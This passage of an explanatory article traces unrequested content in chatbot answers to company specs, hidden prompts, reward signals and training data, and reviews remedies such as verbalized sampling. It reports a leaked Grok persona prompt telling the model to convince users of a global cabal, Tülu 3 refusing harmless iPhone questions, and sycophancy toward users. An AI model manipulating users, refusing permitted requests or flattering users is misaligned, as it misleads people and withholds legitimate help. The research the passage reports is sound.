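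The October revision of the Spec leaves most questions of style to the user's preferences, whereas the August edition had rules about being warm and using a particular text format. Anthropic relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes the January 2026 constitution as a move away from training Claude to follow a simple list.

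The choice of edition matters because OpenAI has published eight since May 2024. A warm opening from a model trained in the summer of 2026 could match the August edition but nothing in the later one.

The Spec also suggests testing whether the chatbot keeps adding a warning after the user has clearly asked it to stop. Users can override the Spec's defaults but not its rules at the "developer", "system" and "root" levels, although a developer can change the "developer" rules. A warning that persists may therefore come from one of these levels, or the chatbot may simply have failed to follow the user's instruction. Comparing the warning with the wording of the Spec is the best way to tell which.

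Context from earlier conversations can make a remark legitimate even if it seems unrequested. In one of OpenAI's new examples, a user who once asked the chatbot to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether this is an intended exception, a question that would be nagging without the earlier request. It disapproves of both placing the order without comment and refusing outright.

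The published documents are often not enough to judge an answer. The Independence Day lecture from the 2025 Model Spec plainly breaks both companies' rules, but readers can't tell from either document whether the doctor's visit in the swimming answer is a useful warning or a needless caveat. A breach also doesn't prove that the company has a secret rule, since models don't always follow the published ones. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the company's published rules.

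### What stays unpublished

OpenAI says its public Model Spec, though incomplete, is fully consistent with its intentions. It has also promised to be open about significant changes made through system messages or because of local laws, but not to publish every system message. Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and the constitution explains their role but doesn't include them all. The constitution doesn't apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models.

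The prompts that other businesses write for their products usually stay hidden too. Even within one company's chatbot, the instructions can vary between modes. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for several of its characters in 2025. One prompt included an instruction to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Someone who checked only the ordinary assistant's prompt would not have found the source of such a claim.

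Companies disclose even less about training. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scores xAI zero on disclosing which data from its own products it uses to build its models. So although Grok's prompts are public, an outsider can't look up whether a phrase in its answers came from earlier conversations with users.

This leaves some habits without an obvious source. In October 2026, Willison quoted Jason Koebler of 404 Media, who complained that ChatGPT was increasingly telling people with ordinary technical problems that they had discovered something newsworthy and that his publication could help. An instruction to promote one small news site would be strange, and the habit seems to have grown gradually and to affect one kind of request. Both points make training or web search a more likely source than an edited prompt. To tell which, someone would need to repeat the requests with search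 switched off.

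## Tracing an addition to training data and rewards

A habit that persists after memory, search and the company's instructions have been ruled out most likely comes from training. Finding where in training is harder, because a model keeps no record of which examples taught it what. An investigator has to find a dataset or reward that contains the habit, then show that changing it changes the habit. Three investigations have tried to trace habits this way, looking at a reward signal at OpenAI, the stories in Olmo 3's training data, and the fine-tuning examples behind the open model Tülu 3. Only the Tülu 3 researchers removed the suspected cause and retrained the model.

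### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI first saw its goblin problem clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the company wasn't especially alarmed. These percentages don't show how common the words were. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the release, a 175% rise would mean fewer than three in 10,000 did so afterwards.

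With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time the company found a pattern. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblins. To see what this means per answer, suppose that 1,000 answers contain 30 mentions. (The 30 is invented, and any other total would give the same ratio.) The 25 Nerdy answers would contain 20 of the mentions, or 0.8 each. The other 975 answers would contain 10, or about 0.01 each. In percentages:

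(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Nerdy answers therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per answer as answers without that personality. The cause could have been the instruction to use language playfully in the personality's system prompt. People who choose Nerdy may also ask about fantasy games more often than other people do. Neither explanation easily accounts for the one-third of mentions that appeared in answers without that personality.

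OpenAI then used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers that the model had given to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

That figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. A reward with no bias for or against creatures would favour them in about half the datasets. A share of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 of them favouring creatures. Even with only 21 datasets, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time, if the datasets were independent.

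Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblin answers scored higher only because some tasks are more likely to produce them. It doesn't show whether the reward was higher because of the word itself or because of a playful tone that often came with it. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again. Either way, answers with goblins score higher, so training makes them more likely.

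The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain the goblins in other answers. It tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though they started much lower without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour, since reinforcement learning doesn't reliably limit a behaviour to the conditions where it was rewarded.

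The conclusion is reasonable, but some other change in training that encouraged creatures everywhere could have produced the same parallel rise. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, would be a much stronger test, but the company's account doesn't describe one.

It does describe a feedback loop that could make the habit stronger:

1. The reward gives higher scores to a playful style.
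2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin metaphor.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model generates during training.
4. The company uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces the tic even more readily.

Step 4 makes the habit hard to remove, because a later model can learn to mention goblins from the fine-tuning examples even if the company has deleted the reward. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

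After the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned the creatures less often. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples that contained the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anybody found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy prompt can't explain why it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This is probably the best evidence that the habit had become part of the model.

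Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from Codex's instructions before starting it. Users can therefore compare answers with and without the instruction to see how much of the habit it was hiding, which is rarely possible with a commercial product.

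### The lighthouse stories

OpenAI could look inside its own training process, but researchers outside a company usually have to work backwards from the answers. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) did this with chatbots' stories. They sent five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons before it answers.

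Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse and 26.5% an Elias. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories: "lighthouse", the names Elias, Mara and Elara, and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. The researchers chose these words because they were common in the stories, so a high percentage was expected, but the words are surprisingly rare elsewhere.

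Hamilton and Mimno compared the stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, and with fiction in the data used to train Olmo 3. These are some of the rates, in uses per million words:

| Word | Chatbots' stories | Published novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
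| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the chatbots' stories as in the novels, and about 46 times as common as in the post-training stories. Amateur fiction from Reddit had rates similar to the novels'. The researchers used a small classifier to pick out the fiction, and in a test, about a quarter of what it labelled fiction was something else. These errors would lower some of the rates, but not by a factor of several hundred.

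The table also suggests that the names and the lighthouse may have different sources. "Elara" is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pre-training fiction, and "Elias" is 13 times as common. Post-training data is therefore a plausible source for the names, perhaps because older chatbots wrote some of those stories. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training stories and "keeper" is slightly rarer, so something else must have amplified those words.

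Only 3.8% of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the words come from the later stages, and note that all current models have probably learned from some of the same preference data. In UltraFeedback, one of the collections they examined, 13.8% of the stories contained one of the words, compared with 2.6% of those derived from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

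The evidence that the preference data caused the lighthouse mentions is still weak. For pairs of answers, the researchers counted mentions only in the preferred answer. But a model trained on pairs learns from the difference between the two answers. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs wouldn't train the model to favour them. Counting mentions in both answers would be an easy improvement.

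The 3.8% may also understate how much the data could teach a model about answering a bare request. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, presumably written in response to requests more specific than "Write a story". The relevant figure would be the share of lighthouse stories among answers to similarly open requests, which could be much higher, since the lighthouse stories were concentrated among the more generic fiction.

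Nobody has shown why so few examples produced such a dominant habit. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would rule out many of the stories in the data and leave harmless ones about lighthouse keepers. They leave testing this conjecture to future work. Even if it is right, it explains only part of the pattern, because a story about a bus driver in Leeds is just as safe as one about Elias.

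### Where Olmo's stories lost their variety

A different study of Olmo 3 gives some reason to doubt that preference data did most of the damage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, collected 16 answers to each request from the model at every stage of its post-training. They measured how much the answers differed in meaning, using embeddings, and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pre-trained model's variety:

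| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

In the version that reasons first, the kind Hamilton and Mimno tested, nearly all of the loss of variety happened during supervised fine-tuning, before the model saw any preference pairs. Two other models had written its fine-tuning examples. The direct version's examples came from a wider range of sources, and that version lost more during preference training. Because both versions went through the same kinds of training, Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data helps determine where variety disappears. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built the direct version on top of the fine-tuned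 reasoning version.

The researchers also calculated how many clearly different stories the 16 answers amounted to. The pre-trained model produced the equivalent of 6.9 different stories, and both finished versions about 2.6. A grader model preferred the finished versions' stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept almost all of the variety, but the grader preferred their stories only about half the time. They had received no training aimed at better stories, so their variety is not evidence that developers could have improved the stories without losing variety.

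*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's answers, depending on the model and the dataset. That fits the results for Olmo 3, where the broader set of examples restored some of the variety that the narrower one had removed.

Neither study of Olmo counted lighthouses at each training stage. Preference training could have reduced variety only a little overall and still determined which stories remained. This is fairly easy to test with the released checkpoints, by asking each one for 1,000 stories and counting how many include a lighthouse. The pre-trained model would need a slightly different prompt, because it continues text and doesn't reliably follow requests.

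### Raters' taste for the familiar

Preference data could also narrow a model's answers more generally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar, predictable text, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias. The bias is plausible because psychology experiments have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to trust statements that are easy to read.

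The paper expresses the idea as a formula for the reward r that an answer y to a request x receives:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the pre-trained model would give that answer. The researchers use this probability as a measure of how typical the text is. The weight α sets how much typicality adds to the reward, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

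Suppose the pre-trained model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α is 0.6. The most common joke then gets a reward 0.6 × (log 0.5 − log 0.2) ≈ 0.55 higher than the rarest. In the standard model of pairwise comparisons, raters would choose the most common joke over the rarest about 63% of the time.

Training can turn this mild preference into a strong one. If developers train the model to maximise the reward while penalising it for moving away from the pre-trained model, the ideal result is:

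π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.2, γ is 4, so each joke's original probability is raised to the fourth power and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The other factor cancels out because the jokes are equally good.

| Joke | Before | Fourth power | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee gets mugged | 50% | 0.0625 | 87% |
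| Sad coffee is "depresso" | 30% | 0.0081 | 11% |
| Cold brew took a gap year | 20% | 0.0016 | 2% |

The jokes come from the paper, but the numbers are invented to show how a model could end up telling one joke nearly every time even though raters only slightly preferred it.

To test whether raters have this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one pre-trained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, or about a 59% chance.

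The result shows that people prefer predictable text among equally correct answers, but some of that preference may be justified, because a typical answer may also be clearer, better organised or more complete. In a further test on four preference datasets, pre-trained models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one 52% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 had labelled one of those datasets, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters.

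The measured α also does not easily explain the collapse in the example. The researchers estimated α using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token answer, the measured 0.57 therefore corresponds to a weight of only about 0.03. With β at 0.1, γ would be about 1.3 for a joke of that length and 1.02 for a 300-token story. By this arithmetic, typicality bias alone would sharpen short answers somewhat and long stories hardly at all, unless β were very small.

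The theory predicts that a model will concentrate on whatever the pre-trained model was already most likely to produce, which needn't be lighthouses and could be something rare. If the pre-trained model set 2% of its stories in a lighthouse and 1% in each of 98 other places, a γ of 4 would raise the lighthouse's share to 14%. Whether this happened is unknown, because Hamilton and Mimno measured how often "lighthouse" occurs in the training text, not how often the pre-trained model sets its stories in one.

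*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how it rates other writing. This is somewhat reassuring, because if model raters favored predictable text more with each round of training, companies that use them could end up with blander and blander models.

### Tracing a fault to fine-tuning examples

Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest stage to investigate when the data is public, because the model imitates written examples that anybody can search. A keyword search is sometimes enough. Murray and colleagues noticed that Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, so they searched its fine-tuning data for the phone's name. They found several examples in which the assistant refused to give technical details about it.

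A keyword search can't find a trigger like a formal tone. For such triggers, the researchers built TURF, which looks for features of a request that often accompany a particular fault in the training data. It starts with a faulty answer, often one found by their search tool SURF.

1. Before the search, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every request in the training data and ten of every answer. A request might get "uses formal vocabulary" and an answer "provides code examples".
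2. TURF converts the descriptions into embeddings and sorts those of the requests into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.
3. A model describes the faulty answer in ten ways without knowing what the fault is. A different model, which does know, picks the three descriptions most responsible for it.
4. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
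5. It looks up the requests that led to those answers and counts how often each cluster appears among them.
6. It then checks which of these clusters match the faulty request. The matching feature with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

In step 3, the model isn't given the fault because, when it was, it tended to write descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which were true but useless for finding similar training examples.

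One traced fault was Tülu 3's tendency to write code when a request used elaborate language. TURF linked 831 of the 1,000 closest matches for code-heavy answers to highly formal wording. The word "elucidate", for instance, occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

Tülu 3 also sometimes said that its own maker, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had created other companies' models. The count here was only 212 out of 1,000, but it could hardly have been higher, because the training data contains just 220 requests about the model's identity among about 940,000 examples. This small amount of data was enough to teach the model who made it and to make it give the same answer about its competitors.

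TURF's counts also don't adjust for how common a feature is in the whole dataset. If most requests of every kind were formally worded, formal wording would get a high count for almost any fault. The figure for "elucidate" helps because it shows that the wording is concentrated in coding data. Anyone using a similar tool should make the same comparison before trusting the top result.

### Removing the examples

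A high count shows that a feature and a fault occur together in the data. Murray and colleagues tested whether the data causes the fault by changing the examples and training new models.

Their simplest case was the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 tends to add to solutions of two-part mathematics problems. The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with parts labelled "1." and "2." When the researchers deleted the phrase from all the examples and trained a new model on them, that model never used it in their tests. When they varied the number of examples with and without the phrase, how often the model used it changed too. This is unusually clear evidence of where an addition came from, and it rules out pre-training as the source, because the same pre-trained model didn't produce the phrase after training on examples that lacked it.

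The other experiment concerned a more harmful habit, rejecting true claims about inventions. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 examples that teach the model to disagree with users when necessary. Around 250 of these correct false claims about inventions, such as a question's assumption that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format. When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't invented it.

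The researchers could reduce these false corrections either by removing some of the 250 examples or by adding similar questions with true claims. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so it kept most of the skill that the examples were meant to teach. Removing the whole collection of 11,000 also made the model less inclined to contradict people in general. The rest of the collection had therefore contributed to the problem, which a search that stopped at the 250 examples would have missed.

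Unprompted content sometimes comes from bad training data. One person in the data asked how to ignite a child's passion for reading, and the answer was a story called "Alex's Literary Adventure". From many examples like this, Tülu 3 learned to answer some simple questions with fiction, and it did so on about 8% of the questions the researchers tried. The cause was poor quality control, though a reader who saw one of these stories might attribute it to a strong preference for narrative in the model.

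These experiments changed only the fine-tuning data and didn't repeat all of post-training. Murray and colleagues also tracked several habits through Tülu 3's later training stages. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but the habits generally persisted. Larger versions of the model learned them too, although the smallest was affected most consistently.

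### What pre-training contributes

Recent studies seem to disagree about whether pre-training or post-training matters more. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

The strongest evidence for pre-training as a source concerns stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from several families of models. It compared the probabilities that the models assigned to paired sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply during the first 6.82% of pre-training. It then stayed fairly stable through every later stage, although some kinds of stereotype shifted slightly.

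The researchers also compared how often the words in each sentence occur near each other in the training text with how often they would by chance. From early in pre-training, models tended to favour the stereotype more strongly when its words occurred together more often. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the models had learned the association from the text. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined the neurons of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and similarly found that post-training had little or no effect on how they encode social bias.

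Changing the pre-training text has mixed effects. When Yahia and colleagues compared 25 mixtures of training text, leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Chance also affects the scores. Ten models that differed only in their random starting values had similar overall scores, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

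Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about countries. They gave seven pre-trained models and their chat versions short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The models had to say which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and reversed the question to cancel out preferences unrelated to the countries themselves.

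Six of the seven pre-trained models were close to neutral. The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose score for favouring China went from −0.15 to +2.91 after post-training. The scores are logarithms of odds, so the odds went from slightly worse than even to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region.

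The title overstates these results. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six out of seven, in either direction, about one time in eight. Of the four Chinese chat models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent concede that the pre-trained models may have had preferences that a forced choice between A and B didn't reveal. The study locates the change in post-training but doesn't show whether it came from human raters, written examples or a company's rules.

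The two studies are compatible. A pre-trained model can assign a high probability to "lazy" after "Italy" because people have written such sentences, without favouring Italy or its opponent in a dispute. Pre-training seems to supply most of the associations, while post-training more strongly influences which of them the assistant acts on.

Chatbots' tendency to agree with the user comes mostly from post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested whether models changed their answers in response to irrelevant cues, such as a suggested answer. Four of five pre-trained models changed their answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained versions. But the pre-trained models already contained a weak internal signal for these biases, which post-training made three to five times as strong.

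Post-training can also reduce a bias in one kind of test and increase it in another. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked the model directly whether it agreed with negative statements linking "black" to guilt or weapons, the rate of biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the rate of negative associations with "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

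Some of the 91.4% may reflect associations with the colour black rather than race. The post-trained model seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours, since it gave almost the same answers when the prompt said they were colours. When the prompt instead used names that suggest a person's race, the rate was 38.5%. Sun and colleagues argue that failing to recognise race is itself the problem, because it stops the model from applying what it learned about avoiding racial bias. In one experiment on a smaller Llama model, they made the model represent the words as races, which reduced the negative associations from 97.3% to 71.2%.

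These results offer a rough guide to where the additions in a single answer came from. In the swimming example, a model could easily pick up the link between old age and fear of water in pre-training. The opening praise and the offer of a six-week plan look more like products of post-training. These are only guesses, because a model could also have learned the link with fear from fine-tuning examples about older people.

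### Why outsiders rarely get this far

OpenAI could solve its goblin problem because it had the fine-tuning data, the reward scores, and records of which answers used the Nerdy personality. An outsider could have noticed that goblins became more common after GPT-5.1, and could have compared Nerdy with the other personalities by repeated sampling, but could not have learned from the answers that a reward favoured goblins.

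Openly downloadable models are easier to investigate. Researchers can compare the pre-trained and chat versions, as Bladon and Bent did, to learn roughly when a habit appeared. But many of these models come without their training data, so researchers can't look for the examples that taught the habit. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the pre-trained versions of their models, so outside researchers can't even compare versions of the chatbots most people use.

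Open models such as Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 can stand in for other models, but conclusions about those models are then less certain. Hamilton and Mimno could search the training data of only one of their four models. The other three may write about lighthouses because they were trained on the same public datasets or on each other's stories, or for a reason unrelated to Olmo's data.

The same limits apply to ChatGPT's reported tendency to tell people that their ordinary technical problems are newsworthy. If the tendency comes from training, sending the same requests to older models that are still available could show roughly when it started. Only OpenAI has the records needed to tell whether it came from a reward, a batch of examples or raters' preferences.

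## Reducing unwanted additions

Users who have confirmed a chatbot's habit can respond to it without knowing its cause. They can edit the answer, change the request, ask for several answers or consult another source. The best choice depends mostly on whether they know what they want instead and whether they need one good answer or many.

### Editing the answer or filling the gap

Editing by hand is usually the quickest way to fix a single text. If the swimming answer recommends an AI coaching app, the user can delete that sentence. This doesn't affect the next answer, though, and it works poorly for omissions, because the user has to know what is missing before they can add it.

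Users who know what they want can say so in the request. "Write a story about Denise, a bus driver in Leeds who never forgives her brother" rules out a character named Elara and a lesson about forgiveness. This often works for political essays too, since most models in IssueBench usually took the side they were asked to take. But every request leaves something open, so the model may still add details the user didn't ask for, such as a lighthouse.

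### Forbidding the addition

People often know only what they don't want, so they forbid it. The best test of this approach is *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, November 2026), which draws on 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Every story in the main test had to include five things, supplied as words or pictures. The paper compares eight strategies, one of which was to give no instruction about names.

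They measured repetition with the Slop Ratio (SR), the chance that two characters drawn at random share a name. ("Slop" is slang for repetitive machine-written text.) If c is the number of characters with a particular name and N is the total number of characters, then:

SR = Σc(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

If four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six have unique names, Elara contributes 4 × 3 = 12 to the sum and each unique name contributes 1 × 0 = 0. The SR is 12 / (10 × 9) = 12/90, or about 13%. The formula doesn't need a list of suspicious names, so it detects newly overused names as easily as known ones.

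Without any instruction about names, the average SR was 7.3%. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names, which is probably what most people would try, didn't help; the SR rose by about one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

Telling each model to avoid its 20 most common names reduced repetition of those names from 7.0% to 0.2%, but repetition of other names rose from 0.2% to 1.4%. One Gemma model used "Hemlock" 44 times, and the name a Qwen model used most changed from "Elara" to "Zog".

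Such lists cut the total repetition from 7.3% to about 1.6%, so Mozo Quesada and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that the lists only displace it. The stranger names may be a bigger problem for a writer. The share of characters whose first name appears in an official register fell from 52% to 20% in the English stories and from 65% to 27% in the Spanish ones.

We would expect some displacement from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model calls its heroine Elara 60% of the time, Hemlock 20% of the time, and each of 20 other names 1% of the time. If a ban removes Elara and the other names keep their relative chances, Hemlock rises to 50% and the others to 2.5% each. The chance that two heroines share a name falls only from about 40% to 26%. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar effect with numbers.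 When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

A ban can also lead a model to add something it would otherwise have left out. Llama 3.3 70B gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories before it received the list. Afterward, it named far more characters, including 78 Zorvaths and 73 Zephyrines, and its SR rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

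A model told not to use a word sometimes uses it anyway. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small Qwen model 2,500 prompts with one obvious answer, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use that word. The model used the word in 5% of attempts when its probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when that probability was at least 80%. This is a harsh test, because the model had to reply with one word and there is no good substitute for "Paris", whereas a story has thousands of possible names.

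Telling a model not to use a word can make the word more likely to appear. This happened in 27% of the cases where such an instruction failed, and *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also reports the effect. Even when a ban works, it may only hide the habit, as OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins did.

Banning an addition probably works best when the user doesn't need anything to replace it. For example, an answer can end without offering a six-week plan. When the user does need a replacement, specifying it is safer. "Use names from a 1960s Yorkshire school register" gives the model more guidance than "Don't use Elara".

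### Asking for several answers

A user who wants variety but has no particular alternative in mind can ask for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that raters' taste for typical text narrows models' answers, recommend a method they call verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five responses with a probability for each. The prompt tells the model to sample from the full range of possible responses, or only from those with a probability below 0.10. A request for one story should get the most typical one, so asking for a range should bring the answers closer to the variety the model learned in pre-training.

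In one example, the story had to begin with "Without a goodbye". Three attempts with an ordinary prompt all continued with Elara vanishing and leaving a cold bed. With the new prompt, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased a computer measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

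| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Several answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

A plain list gave nearly all the benefit for jokes but hardly helped for stories, so for stories it is worth asking for the probabilities as well. The simple version of the method reduced quality somewhat, though less for larger models.

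The stated probabilities are only rough. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, then scored its predictions against the real results from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). When the model answered as one imaginary person at a time, the average error was 0.46. When it estimated the whole spread of answers at once, the error was 0.22, much better but still large. In a separate test, telling the model about its bias made no difference.

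Mozo Quesada and colleagues built their most successful strategies on Zhang and colleagues' method:

1. The model writes a story with placeholders, such as [CHAR_1], instead of names.
2. It drafts five sets of names and gives each set a probability.
3. A program checks how common each name was in the model's earlier stories and in the current batch, and uses the higher figure.
4. In the strict version, the program takes the most probable set in which every name accounts for less than 2% of characters. If no set qualifies, it takes the least repetitive one.
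5. It puts the names into the story and updates its counts.

The table compares six of the eight strategies. The SR figures leave out Llama 3.3 70B, because it named so few characters without instructions.

| Strategy | Average SR | Real first names in English stories |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 7.3% | 52% |
| List of 20 forbidden names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reviewer that sends back overused names | 1.0% | 38% |
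| Five sets of names, no tracking | 0.8% | 43% |
| Five sets, moderate penalty for repeated names | 0.5% | 44% |
| Five sets, strict limit | 0.4% | 44% |

Most of the improvement came from drafting several sets, which cut the SR by 89% before any tracking. Tracking matters more over a long series of stories, because a model that starts afresh each time has no record of the names it has already used. One Qwen model named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories without tracking, but the name soon almost disappeared when tracking was used.

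The 0.4% makes this method look somewhat better than it is, because it counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. Two-part names made up about 40% of the names under this method, compared with at most 5% without instructions. When only first names are counted, SR was 1.0% for the strict version and 1.1% for the reviewer, so the two performed about equally well.

The stories may not have been better either. Three readers, one of them the study's first author, compared stories without knowing which strategy had produced them. They preferred the strict version's names to the ordinary ones in six of eight decided comparisons, but found the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Both results could easily be due to chance. Changing the names also does little to make the plots more varied. When the researchers dropped the five required things, the stories became more alike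 whatever the characters were called.

A user can copy most of this method by asking for a story with placeholders, asking for five sets of names with probabilities, picking one set at random and keeping a list of the names they have used. While the list has fewer than 50 names, a single use is more than 2% of the total, so the rule is not to repeat any. Building a profile of a model's habits from hundreds of stories and applying the limit automatically requires a program. The full method uses about 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. For one story, filling in the placeholders by hand is easier.

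The same approach could help with advice, though the study didn't test this. A user could ask for five different ways for a 70-year-old to start swimming, and the list might include the group class or the shallow lake that the first answer left out.

### Stating a country and what should follow from it

When an answer is written for the wrong country, the natural remedy is to name the right one. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (December 2025) tested a version of this called cultural prompting, in which the system prompt names the country whose culture the model should reflect. They gave eight models a 24-question survey about values, such as attitudes to work and authority. They ran it 50 times for each of six countries, then compared the answers with published survey results.

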